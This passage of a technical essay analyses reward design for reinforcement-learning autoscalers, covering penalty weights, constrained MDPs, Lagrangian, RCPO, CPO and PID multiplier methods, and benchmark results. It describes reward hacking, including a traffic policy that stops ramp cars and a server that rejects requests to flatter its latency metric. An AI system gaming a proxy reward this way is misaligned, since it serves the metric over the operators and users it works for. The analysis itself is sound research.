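The stated reward rules this out on most workloads. On bursty traffic, DDPG ran about 1.3 fewer replicas than the HPA, which saves 0.013 per step, or about 3 over 240 steps, but it also had 95 more violations, each with a penalty of 1. If the runs were longer than stated, they would need to last about 7,500 steps for the saving to offset the violations, and roughly 30,000 or more on periodic, variable, ramp and flash traffic. Even the random controller scored better than DDPG on the variable traffic that DDPG trained on, because it had 676 fewer violations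 and its extra replicas lowered its reward by only about 10 over 240 steps.

Reward hacking, or gaming, means exploiting a gap between the reward used in training (the proxy reward) and the designer's real goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, identify it by a higher proxy reward together with a lower true reward. DDPG does not meet this criterion, because its proxy reward was also low. It trained on the same penalty for violations as the other five algorithms, although Zhang and colleagues present its result as a warning against minimising cost without regard to the SLO.

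Constant traffic is an exception. There DDPG averaged 0.9 violations and the HPA had none, but the HPA ran twice as many replicas. Assuming the run had 240 steps, the stated reward totals −3.3 for DDPG and −4.8 for the HPA, and DDPG was in violation for about 0.4% of steps, nearly four times a 0.1% budget. The violation penalty is too small on this workload, because the policy that exceeds such a budget earns the higher reward.

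Zhang and colleagues attribute DDPG's failure to the conversion of its output into discrete actions. Every output below −0.6 removes two replicas, every output between −0.6 and −0.2 removes one, and so on up to adding two. DDPG and TD3 learn by shifting their output slightly in the direction that seems to raise the reward, but a small shift changes the action only when the output crosses from one range into the next. The learner therefore gets almost no guidance most of the time and erratic guidance near the thresholds. An output stuck below −0.6 takes the service down to one replica and keeps it there, while an output stuck above 0.6 takes it up to ten.

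TD3's averages suggest that some seeds got stuck at the minimum number of replicas and others at the maximum. On every workload, its mean violation count is about 60% of DDPG's and its mean cost is 4.7 times DDPG's, close to what would result if three of the five seeds had stayed at one replica and two at ten. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues do not list the seeds separately, though they do report that some learned working policies and others degenerated. If it is right, the same reward and algorithm led to both extremes, and the violation penalty cannot explain the difference.

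SAC complicates the explanation because its output goes through the same conversion, yet it had the fewest violations of all on variable and bursty traffic. Zhang and colleagues credit SAC's built-in random exploration. Their published settings list no exploration noise for DDPG or TD3, so a lack of exploration may matter as much as the conversion. They also warn that 50,000 steps is a short training run for SAC, TD3 and DDPG, and leave longer training to future work. The benchmark doesn't establish why DDPG failed to maximize its reward.

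The other learned controllers mostly ran more capacity than the HPA. On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the HPA (13.7 against 30.0) at 24% higher cost. This is a good trade at λ = 1, because about 16 avoided violations outweigh roughly 1.3 of extra replica cost over 240 steps. On the variable traffic it trained on, PPO cost more than the HPA and had slightly more violations, with a large spread between seeds.

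A controller that learns poorly can also be expensive. When Fettes and colleagues trained their controller from scratch on less than half the usual data, it violated its latency limit 38% of the time while allocating 322% more cores than the fully trained version. Khilji and colleagues found a similar failure in Rossi's autoscaler, which keeps learning while it runs. When they froze its policy, its cost rose from 204 to 609, as measured by its own cost function. Even while learning, it scored worse on ordinary traffic than an HPA-like rule.

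### Harm that the violation signal leaves out

A learner can also score well on its reward, stay within budget as the reward measures it, and still serve users poorly. Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards by the kind of mistake. A misweighted reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalizing violations too lightly. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of travel time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too narrow an area or period.

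In one study, researchers trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and blood-sugar control. They classified four of the rewards as misweighted and five as having an ontological or scope error. The true reward dropped for one of the misweighted rewards and for four of the others. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a designer who only adjusts weights may overlook the worse mistakes.

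In one traffic simulation, a learned policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short journeys, but the training reward is average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the cars on the ramp never arrived. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, even though its travel time grows without limit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same case as one of its five examples of reward hacking.

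An online service has a similar problem when latency is measured only on the requests it answers. In a hypothetical case, the single server from the first section can finish 100 requests per second and receives 110. If it rejects 30 of them at random, the other 80 have a mean latency of 50 ms and a p99 of about 230 ms, well within a 500 ms objective. The reward therefore contains no violation penalty and no incentive to pay for a second server, even though 27% of requests fail.

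Adding failures to the reward helps only if they are penalized enough. Zhang and colleagues treat a step as a violation when the error rate passes 5%, so a controller could fail 4.9% of requests all day without a penalty. Shaikh and colleagues' reward gives the share of successful requests a weight of 0.12 and latency a weight of 0.55. Suppose their service dropped a fifth of its requests, and average latency, measured only on completed requests, fell from 50 ms to 20 ms. The latency term would gain 0.275 and the success term would lose 0.024. Nothing suggests that their trained controller behaved this way.

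The reward can also miss harm that arrives after a delay. In Fettes and colleagues' demonstration with too few cores, violations did not begin until three seconds after the cut, and they continued for 22 seconds. In a constructed example using their reward at α = 1, a service needs 30% of the cores, which earns 0.7 per second. Cutting to 10% earns 0.9 per second until the violations begin. Compared with keeping 30%, the cut gains 0.2 per second for three seconds, then loses 1.7 per second for 22 seconds.

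With Fettes and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9 per second, the loss is about 20 times the gain, so a good learner avoids the cut. Penney and colleagues discount much faster, by a factor of 0.8 every 0.2 seconds, which makes the gain about three times the loss and the cut worth making. Fast discounting may be reasonable for their controller, which throttles background jobs, if its actions take effect sooner. The same discount factor can therefore be safe on one system and cause shortages on another.

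A penalty of any size has no effect on a policy if the violation never occurs during training. RLScale-Bench is weak evidence of this. PPO had 13.7 violations on bursty traffic and 19.1 on flash traffic, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to traffic it had not seen in training. But PPO also had 12.6 on the traffic it trained on, and the HPA, which does not train, had 30 on bursty traffic. Sudden spikes are hard for any controller that has to wait for new capacity. To isolate the effect of training, the benchmark would also need agents trained on bursts.

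Golla and colleagues give a cleaner test, because poor learning cannot affect the result. They took the exact optimal policy for their smallest system and left it unchanged while they varied the background traffic. When the traffic arrived at random instead of on a fixed schedule, with the same average, the policy cost 11% more than the new optimum. When the traffic volume rose by half, the policy cost 23% more than the optimum, while a simple rule that reserves room for critical tasks, also left unchanged, cost 6% more. The reward was correct and the policy was optimal for the original traffic, so the extra cost came from the mismatch between the new traffic and the model.

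### Better learners and faulty rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the invented service, the training reward is hackable if it uses λ = 1 and the operator's true penalty for a violation is 10. Moving from 5 replicas to 4 then raises the training reward from −0.0505 to −0.0460 and lowers the true reward from −0.055 to −0.100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases or if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

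Almost every practical reward is therefore hackable in principle, but the harm depends on whether training reaches the harmful policies. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often reach them. Larger networks, longer training and finer control often raised the proxy reward or left it about the same while the true reward fell. In four of their nine cases the change was abrupt, as with the car that stopped merging. The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so their agreement in an older controller's logs is weak evidence that they will agree for a new one.

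In autoscaling, a better learner can therefore make under-provisioning worse. On constant traffic in RLScale-Bench, PPO ran about 2.8 replicas and had no violations, although a single replica earns more of the stated reward. Improving the training without changing the reward would lead the agent to run fewer replicas there and violate the service-level objective more often.

### Measuring the causes together

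One controller can suffer from several of these problems at once. Golla and colleagues solved their largest system exactly, both with and without discounting, so each problem's share of the excess cost can be measured. Under the optimal policy, missed limits cost the operator 0.078 per task. Without discounting, a policy that perfectly optimized the class-blind reward would raise this cost to 0.170, because that reward underprices critical tasks. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the cost would rise to 0.213. The trained PPO agents averaged 0.300. Of the total excess of 0.222, wrong prices account for 0.092, discounting for 0.043 and imperfect learning for 0.087, which is the most that longer training alone could remove.

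Discounting does far less harm when the penalties are corrected for the success bonus. In the same system, the discounted optimum then costs 4.1% more than the true optimum.

An operator of a real cluster cannot compute the optimum, but can replay recorded traffic in a simulator against every fixed replica count and a few HPA targets. RLScale-Bench allows only ten replica counts, so this check would take ten short runs per workload plus one for each HPA target, and it would have shown DDPG's failure immediately. If a learned controller scores worse than even one of these alternatives on its training traffic and training reward, it has failed to learn that reward. Beating them all is weaker evidence of success. In Golla and colleagues' three larger systems, agents with per-class penalties beat a simple latency rule in every seed but were still far from the optimum.

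## Penalties and constraints as different problems

A reward function penalises service-level violations, so the designer has to guess a penalty weight that keeps the controller within the limit set by the service-level objective. The alternative is to write that limit into the problem as a constraint and compute the weight during optimisation.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary one, but it keeps operating cost and violations as separate quantities. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a controller minimises one cost subject to upper limits on others, such as delays and losses. For an autoscaler the problem is

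minimise C(π) subject to V(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, C(π) is its expected operating cost per step, V(π) is the expected share of steps in violation, and d is the error budget. The usual first move is to combine the two into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ × (V(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is a constant, so minimising L gives the same policy as maximising the simple reward with penalty weight λ. The difference is that λ here is a Lagrange multiplier, so the limit d determines its value. At the solution, λ equals the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the operator allowed slightly more violations. If the cheapest policy already meets the limit, λ is zero.

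### Why the best policy may alternate

In the invented service, no fixed λ yields a violation rate of exactly 0.1%. As λ passes 1.82, the rate drops from 0.6% straight to 0.05%, so the controller either exceeds the budget or leaves half of it unused.

A controller that alternates between 5 and 4 replicas can use the entire violation allowance. Suppose it runs 5 replicas for ten of every eleven hours and 4 for the other. Its violation rate is (10 × 0.05% + 0.6%) ÷ 11 = 0.1%, and it runs 4.91 replicas on average. That saves 65 replica-hours in a 30-day month compared with a constant 5, or just under 2% of the bill.

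The multiplier for the 0.1% limit is 1.82, the value at which 4 and 5 replicas earn the same reward. If the operator doubled the limit to 0.2%, the service could run 4 replicas for three hours out of every eleven. The cost per step would fall by 0.0018, which is 1.82 times the extra 0.001 of permitted violations. For limits below 0.05%, the controller has to mix 5 replicas with 6, and the multiplier jumps to 21.7.

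An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but a CMDP may need a policy that randomises in a few states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run averages, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* gives a similar result for discounted totals. A controller with one violation budget and a thousand states therefore needs to randomise in at most one of them. Randomising matters in the invented service because traffic is steady, so the controller has only one decision to make. With varied traffic, it could usually get close to the limit without randomising, by keeping little spare capacity at some load levels and plenty at others.

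Choosing at random every 15 seconds would not work on a real cluster, where a replica can take longer than that to start. With a single limit, though, a fixed rotation is also optimal, so the controller can alternate in long blocks without randomness. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári points out that randomised decisions are hard to justify to customers and engineers because they are difficult to explain and account for. In theory, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. In the invented service, ruling out randomised decisions loses the 2% saving, which few operators would miss.

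### The zero duality gap and what it leaves open

For any λ, the minimum of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the cost of every policy that meets the limit, because V(π) − d is zero or negative for such a policy. In the invented service, λ = 1 gives a bound of 0.0460 − 0.0010 = 0.0450 per step, and λ = 10 also gives 0.0450. The highest bound, 0.0491 at λ = 1.82, equals the cost of running 4.91 replicas. The duality gap, which is the difference between the highest bound and the true optimum, is zero here. If the operator forbade alternation, the cheapest acceptable choice would be 5 replicas at 0.0500, and the gap would be 0.0009.

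*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for any CMDP in which rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. The result is not obvious, because expected cost is not a convex function of the policy. The proof describes each policy by how often it produces each combination of state and action. Cost and violations are linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies can be achieved by a single policy, so the problem becomes a linear program.

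The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 when γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability is known only to lie within a range and the policy must allow for the worst case. The duality gap in that example is not zero, though it vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. An autoscaler that must meet its objective under any plausible traffic pattern is closer to this case.

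A zero gap does not guarantee that a designer can solve the problem by finding the right λ and training on it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which an agent moves among three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base, which it has to leave after every step. Choosing at random between the two allowed moves at each place solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place.

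No fixed weighting leads a learner to a policy that spends enough time in both monitored regions. Suppose each step at the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a monitored region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every place earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including policies that never visit one of the regions.

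The two results are compatible because zero duality gap concerns the optimal cost, and the counterexample concerns recovering a policy. At the best λ, every solution of the constrained problem also minimises the Lagrangian, but other policies may minimise it too. The same ambiguity arises in the invented service at λ = 1.82, where running 4 replicas, running 5 and every mixture of the two receive the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour the ten-to-one rotation over a constant 4 replicas, even though running 4 constantly exceeds the budget.

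A single limit is easier for an autoscaler to handle, since any λ between 1.82 and 21.7 gives a policy that meets the limit at slightly too high a cost. In the monitoring problem, the two requirements compete for the agent's time, so raising the weight on one region takes time away from the other. An operator who divides a fixed pool of replicas among several services, each with its own objective, could face the same conflict. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues handle it by adjusting the multipliers while the controller runs, so that the controller switches between policies as one requirement or another falls behind.

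### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their first example is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. The cosine can represent operating cost and the sine violations. For ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the cost is about 0.87.

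The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x). This function is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is at one end. The minimum is at π/2 (cost 0, violation 1) when c is below 1 and at 0 (cost 1, violation 0) when c is above 1, and the two ends tie when c = 1. No value of c gives π/6, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier, which is about 0.58.

This does not contradict the zero-gap theorem, because the problem does not allow mixing. If only averages mattered, spending half the time at each end would give an average violation of 0.5 at an average cost of 0.5, much lower than 0.87. An autoscaler can alternate in this way, but a trained classifier can't because it is a single set of parameters. So the cosine example applies to a controller only if it has to settle on one configuration. Suppose a fifth replica reduced the violation probability only from 0.6% to 0.5%, and a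 sixth reduced it to 0.05%. With a budget of 0.5%, the best constant count would be 5, but no λ would select it. Below 3.6 the controller would run 4 or fewer, and above 3.6 it would run at least 6. Alternating between 4 and 6 would meet the same budget with 4.36 replicas on average.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about tuning applies more widely. In one example, the task was to train a neural network with at most half its connections active. A search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusts the multiplier during training came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, and it reached 84% accuracy,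 against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between two of the weights might have found one that worked.

Replicas come in whole numbers, so λ can be less precise for an autoscaler than for the classifier and only has to be the right order of magnitude. It would have to be more precise for finer actions, such as adjusting CPU shares or cooling set-points.

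They also argue that constraints improve accountability. Other people can check whether a stated limit is met and see when it is relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect as relaxing a limit but pass for routine tuning. In the invented service, an engineer who changes λ from 2 to 1 raises the violation rate from 0.05% to 0.6%. If the engineer proposed that increase as a change to the error budget, someone would have to approve it.

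Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model which meets its limit on training data may exceed it on new data. Their criticism also excludes penalties on the excess over a limit. If the operator penalised only the part of the long-run violation rate above 0.1%, any λ over 1.82 would lead to the ten-to-one rotation, and even λ = 1,000 would not push the controller to 6 replicas. However, the operator cannot compute this penalty from a single step, because it depends on the rate over the whole period.

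### Whether an objective belongs in a reward

The dispute over autoscaler rewards is part of an older one about reinforcement learning. The reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against a strong version of this view held by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single number cannot represent goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

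*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the disagreement precise by listing the axioms that preferences must satisfy for a reward to represent them. It shows that a CMDP can violate two of these axioms. One is independence, which requires that a preference between two options not change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

If the operator of the invented service must pick one replica count for the whole month, 5 is acceptable and 4 is not. But if the service will run 5 replicas for 95% of the month regardless, and the operator is choosing only for the remaining 5%, then 4 is the better choice, because the monthly violation rate stays acceptable at 0.078% and the bill is lower. A fixed reward per step cannot produce this reversal, since it ranks 4 and 5 the same way whatever happens during the rest of the month. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) likewise show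 in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a wider class of problems, which includes CMDPs, cannot be formulated with a fixed reward for each state and action.

An engineer would find the reversal reasonable, because a controller with more of its violation budget left can take more risk. A reward can also reproduce the reversal if the controller observes how much budget is left. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this by adding the violations accumulated so far to the state and reducing the reward once they pass the limit. The formal result excludes a penalty that stays the same however much of the budget the controller has used.

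Khilji and colleagues go further, recommending that designers derive hard constraints from operational contracts and express them through CMDPs. Their "category error" objection treats an SLO as an invariant that must always hold.

One reply is that an SLO with an error budget is not an invariant, because the budget allows some violations. The CMDP that Khilji and colleagues recommend also tolerates violations up to d, and its solution implies an exchange rate between violations and operating cost. An operator who insists on 0.1% in the invented service accepts, explicitly or not, 1.82 in added operating cost for each further violation avoided.

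Some contracts do put a price on violations, and a penalty is the correct formulation when that price is the provider's only loss. Suppose each violation costs the provider a refund of 1, in units where a replica costs 0.01 per step. Running 4 replicas then costs 0.0460 per step including refunds, while meeting a 0.1% limit on violations would cost 0.0501, about 9% more, with no benefit to the provider. But refunds such as those in ReLeaSER's schedule rarely cover what customers lose.

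"Category error" is therefore too strong a general verdict. The better argument for a constraint is that when traffic changes, the limit stays the same but the right penalty changes, as happened in the invented service when its traffic became burstier.

### Which limit a service promise needs

A limit on the expected violation rate is only one kind of constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define seven, which differ in whether they apply to a total or to each step, and to an average or to every outcome. Let N be the number of 15-second steps in violation during a 30-day month. A 0.1% budget allows B = 172.8 of the month's 172,800 steps. The main options are then:

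| Limit on | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The average | Expected N ≤ B |
| A probability | P(N > B) ≤ δ, for example 1% of months |
| The tail | Average N over the worst 5% of months ≤ B |
| Every month | P(N ≤ B) = 1 |
| Every step | No step is ever in violation |

The CMDP defined above limits only the average of N. The ten-to-one rotation satisfies it, with an expected N of exactly 172.8, but exceeds the budget in about half of all months. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example in which each repetition of an action earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy repeats the action five times and stops. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time and causes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes.

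With a constant 5 replicas, the expected N is 86. If violations were independent, a month over budget would be practically impossible, but real violations come in runs because a queue takes time to clear. If they arrive in separate bursts of 20 steps, or five minutes each, the average is 4.3 bursts a month. Nine bursts are enough to exceed the budget, and about 3% of months have at least that many. The service therefore meets a limit on average violations, using only half the budget, but does not meet a 1% limit on the probability of exceeding the budget in a month.

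The limit on the tail is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR). It accounts for how bad the bad months are, which a limit on their probability ignores. In the burst example, the worst 5% of months average 181 violations, slightly over budget. A CVaR limit suits a contract whose refunds grow with the size of the shortfall. It differs from an objective for tail latency. "p99 under 500 ms" means that at most 1% of requests take longer, so it limits the average of a yes-or-no count. A CVaR limit on latency would limit the mean latency of the slowest 1%.

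Limits on a probability are harder to train for. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable limit on an expected total can guarantee a limit on a probability, but the two are not equivalent. According to Wachi and colleagues, most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approach uses the fact that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, but this can be very cautious. For a monthly budget, the corresponding bound, Markov's inequality, guarantees at most 1% of bad months only if the expected violation rate is at most 0.001%, a hundredth of the budget. The invented service would not reach that rate even with 6 replicas, although it would almost never have a bad month.

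Limits that must hold every month are stricter still. *Saute RL* (2022) trains for them by tracking the remaining budget as part of the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Saute RL's penalty as becoming infinite once the budget is gone. This works only if some policy can stay within the budget every month. Every replica count in the invented service has some chance of a violation, so none can guarantee a month within budget, let alone a month without violations. Limits on every step suit quantities that the controller sets directly, such as the replica count, or can keep well away from a failure point, such as equipment temperature.

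Most SLOs promise a result for each reporting window, so the matching constraint limits the probability that a window misses its target. A limit on average violations is a reasonable substitute when the window is long, violations are not heavily clustered, and the designer sets d well below the published budget. The average should weight all steps equally, but many CMDP methods discount later violations. With γ = 0.99 and 15-second steps, the first 25 minutes of an episode carry 63% of the weight. A controller can satisfy such a discounted limit and still exceed its monthly budget, unless training episodes start at representative points in the month's traffic.

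## Lagrangian methods that adjust the penalty during training

A learner needs a single reward to maximise, even when the designer has stated a limit on violations instead of a price. Lagrangian methods therefore still train on a penalised reward, but they adjust the penalty weight λ along the way. The weight rises while the controller violates its target too often and falls while it has budget to spare. The procedure repeats four steps:

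1. Run the current policy for a block of time steps and measure its violation rate v.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η × (v − d)), where d is the limit and η (eta) is a step size.
3. Improve the policy on the penalised reward, −(c × replicas + λ × violation).
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy and the new λ.

The maximum in step 2 keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the controller for violations. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop as a general scheme behind several named algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, which uses PPO for step 3.

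The designer now has to choose the step size η instead of the penalty weight λ. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a good exchange, because a bad penalty weight makes the learner solve the wrong problem, while a bad step size affects only how well it solves the intended one. The extra computation lengthened training by about 5% in one of their timing tests and by under 2% in the other.

### The update on the invented service

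For the invented service with d = 0.001 and η = 100, we start from λ = 1 and assume that the policy always responds optimally to the current λ.

| Block | λ | Replicas | Violation rate | Change in λ per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.6% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4 | 0.6% | +0.50 |
| 3 to 6 | 2.00 falling to 1.85 | 5 | 0.05% | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1.80 | 4 | 0.6% | +0.50 |
| 8 to 17 | 2.30 falling to 1.85 | 5 | 0.05% | −0.05 |

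At block 18, λ is back at 1.80, and the controller repeats the same cycle forever, with one block at 4 replicas and ten blocks at 5. This is the ten-to-one rotation that solves the constrained problem, with an average violation rate of exactly 0.1%. The update reaches it without using any of the violation probabilities.

The average is exact because λ ends each cycle where it began, so the changes η × (v − d) add up to zero and v averages d. The same holds for other step sizes as long as λ never reaches zero, but η affects how long the controller takes to reach the cycle. With η = 10, it spends the first seventeen blocks at 4 replicas, where violations are six times over budget.

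With η = 10,000, λ jumps from 1 to 51 after one block, which leads the controller to run 6 replicas. By the ninth block λ has fallen to zero, so the controller faces no penalty for violations and runs as few replicas as it can. An aggressive multiplier therefore causes both excessive caution and violations on this service, whereas the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of violations from a slow multiplier and excessive caution from an aggressive one.

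### The average and the last policy

Most training runs end by saving the last policy. On the invented service, that policy runs either 4 replicas or 5, and neither has a violation rate of 0.1%. If training stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the saved controller's violation rate is six times its budget. Averaging the multiplier over the cycle does not help, because the average is 2.05, and the best policy at that value is a constant 5 replicas.

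Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. If the multiplier λ keeps updating and the policy keeps responding optimally, the long-run violation rate meets the limit with probability one, but none of the policies along the way is guaranteed to be close to optimal. Their remedy is to keep adjusting λ after deployment, which requires a policy that takes λ as an input and has trained on many values of it.

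Their cost guarantee is weak for an autoscaler. The average cost can exceed the optimum by up to η × B² ÷ 2, where B is the largest possible difference between one step's violation count (0 or 1) and the limit. With η = 100, that is about 50 per step, while the whole service costs about 0.05. Bringing the guarantee within 10% of the optimum would require an η of about 0.01, and λ would then need over 16,000 blocks to climb from 1 to the point where the controller adds a fifth replica. The published procedure also starts service at λ = 0, so the first block would run with the fewest replicas allowed, and an operator would do better to start λ above 1.82.

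A simpler fix is to save several policies, test each one, and keep the least expensive one that meets the limit. For the hypothetical service, that means running 5 replicas, which costs about 2% more than the rotation.

Researchers have also changed the update so that the last policy converges. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares two such methods with an ordinary one. The ordinary method oscillated, so its last policy violated the limit. Both modified methods approached a nearly optimal policy that met the limit. On the invented service, that policy would have to choose randomly between 4 and 5 replicas, which is impractical on a real cluster.

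### Lag

The cycle in the table arises because replicas come in whole numbers. In real learners, lag also causes oscillation, because a neural network needs many updates to respond to a new λ, and λ responds only to past violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this lag as the root cause of oscillation in Lagrangian training. According to the paper, the problem is worse when a second network learns a separate multiplier for every state, because that network can forget penalties for states that are still dangerous.

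Suppose the policy for the invented service responds to λ five blocks late. The controller then stays at 4 replicas while λ climbs to about 4.5, and stays at 5 until λ has dropped well below the switching point. The cycle lengthens to 6 blocks at 4 replicas and 60 at 5. The average violation rate is still 0.1%, but if a block lasts a day, a month that includes all six days at 4 replicas has a rate of 0.16%.

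### RCPO, CPO and PID control

Three well-known variants each address a different weakness. Reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), introduced by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor in 2018, removes the need to tune the penalty by hand. It subtracts λ times the violation from the reward at every step, so an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy.

The proof that RCPO converges requires λ to change more slowly than the policy, and the policy to change more slowly than the learner's estimate of future reward. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) points out that using three different speeds makes the method hard to optimise in practice. The proof also assumes, as Golla and colleagues note, that every local minimum of the violation rate meets the limit, so it does not cover a limit that no policy can meet.

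Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep violations within a limit during training. Each update considers only policies close to the current one, where a mathematical bound restricts how much the reward and the violations can change. It then looks for an improvement that should stay within the limit. This comes close to guaranteeing the limit at every iteration, but each update needs a slow search. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites an earlier comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

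Stooke and colleagues' own method addresses oscillation. They observe that the standard update is what control engineers call integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors. Such a controller reacts late, since the sum keeps growing until the error has changed sign. They add two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × (v − d) + K_I × I + K_D × D)

Here I is the running sum of v − d, which cannot fall below zero, and D is the increase in v since the last block, or zero if v fell. The proportional term K_P responds at once to the current violation rate, and the derivative term K_D responds to a rising rate before it reaches the limit. Without the integral term, a small violation could persist indefinitely. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

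They tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. Raising K_I reduced the oscillation, but at high values λ swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations during training in all four tasks they examined in detail, for any K_I below 0.1, and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the task they used to demonstrate it.

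PID control cannot remove a cycle that arises because replicas can only be added or removed whole. With K_P = K_I = 100 and no derivative term, the invented service still settles into a cycle of one block at 4 replicas for every ten at 5. PID control can help more when the action is continuous, such as a CPU share. On the cosine example from the previous section, Ramirez and colleagues report that the ordinary update does not converge, while a proportional-integral update with enough damping recovers the constrained solution.

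Stooke and colleagues also address the effect of units. If the invented service counted cost in cents instead of dollars, the switching point would move from 1.82 to 182. With η still at 100, λ would need 164 blocks to reach it from 100, instead of 2 blocks from 1. They rescale the reward and violation terms so that both influence the policy equally when λ = 1. With this rescaling, training barely changed when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

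*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances acting on the violation rate and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula. The paper reports less oscillation than with either update, but only in simulated environments.

### Comparisons with a fixed penalty

No method clearly won in the largest recent comparison. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,480 PPO agents on eight simulated robot tasks. They first trained agents at 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed weight for a given limit with the ordinary update and a PID update, at two limits per task and with ten seeds each.

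The ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while the fixed weight and the PID update each did so in 9. In its other four combinations, the ordinary update exceeded the limit by at most 11%, whereas the PID update averaged a cost of 27.5 on one task with a limit of 10. This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, which had no derivative term and a K_I of 0.0001, 350 times smaller than the step size they used for the ordinary update.

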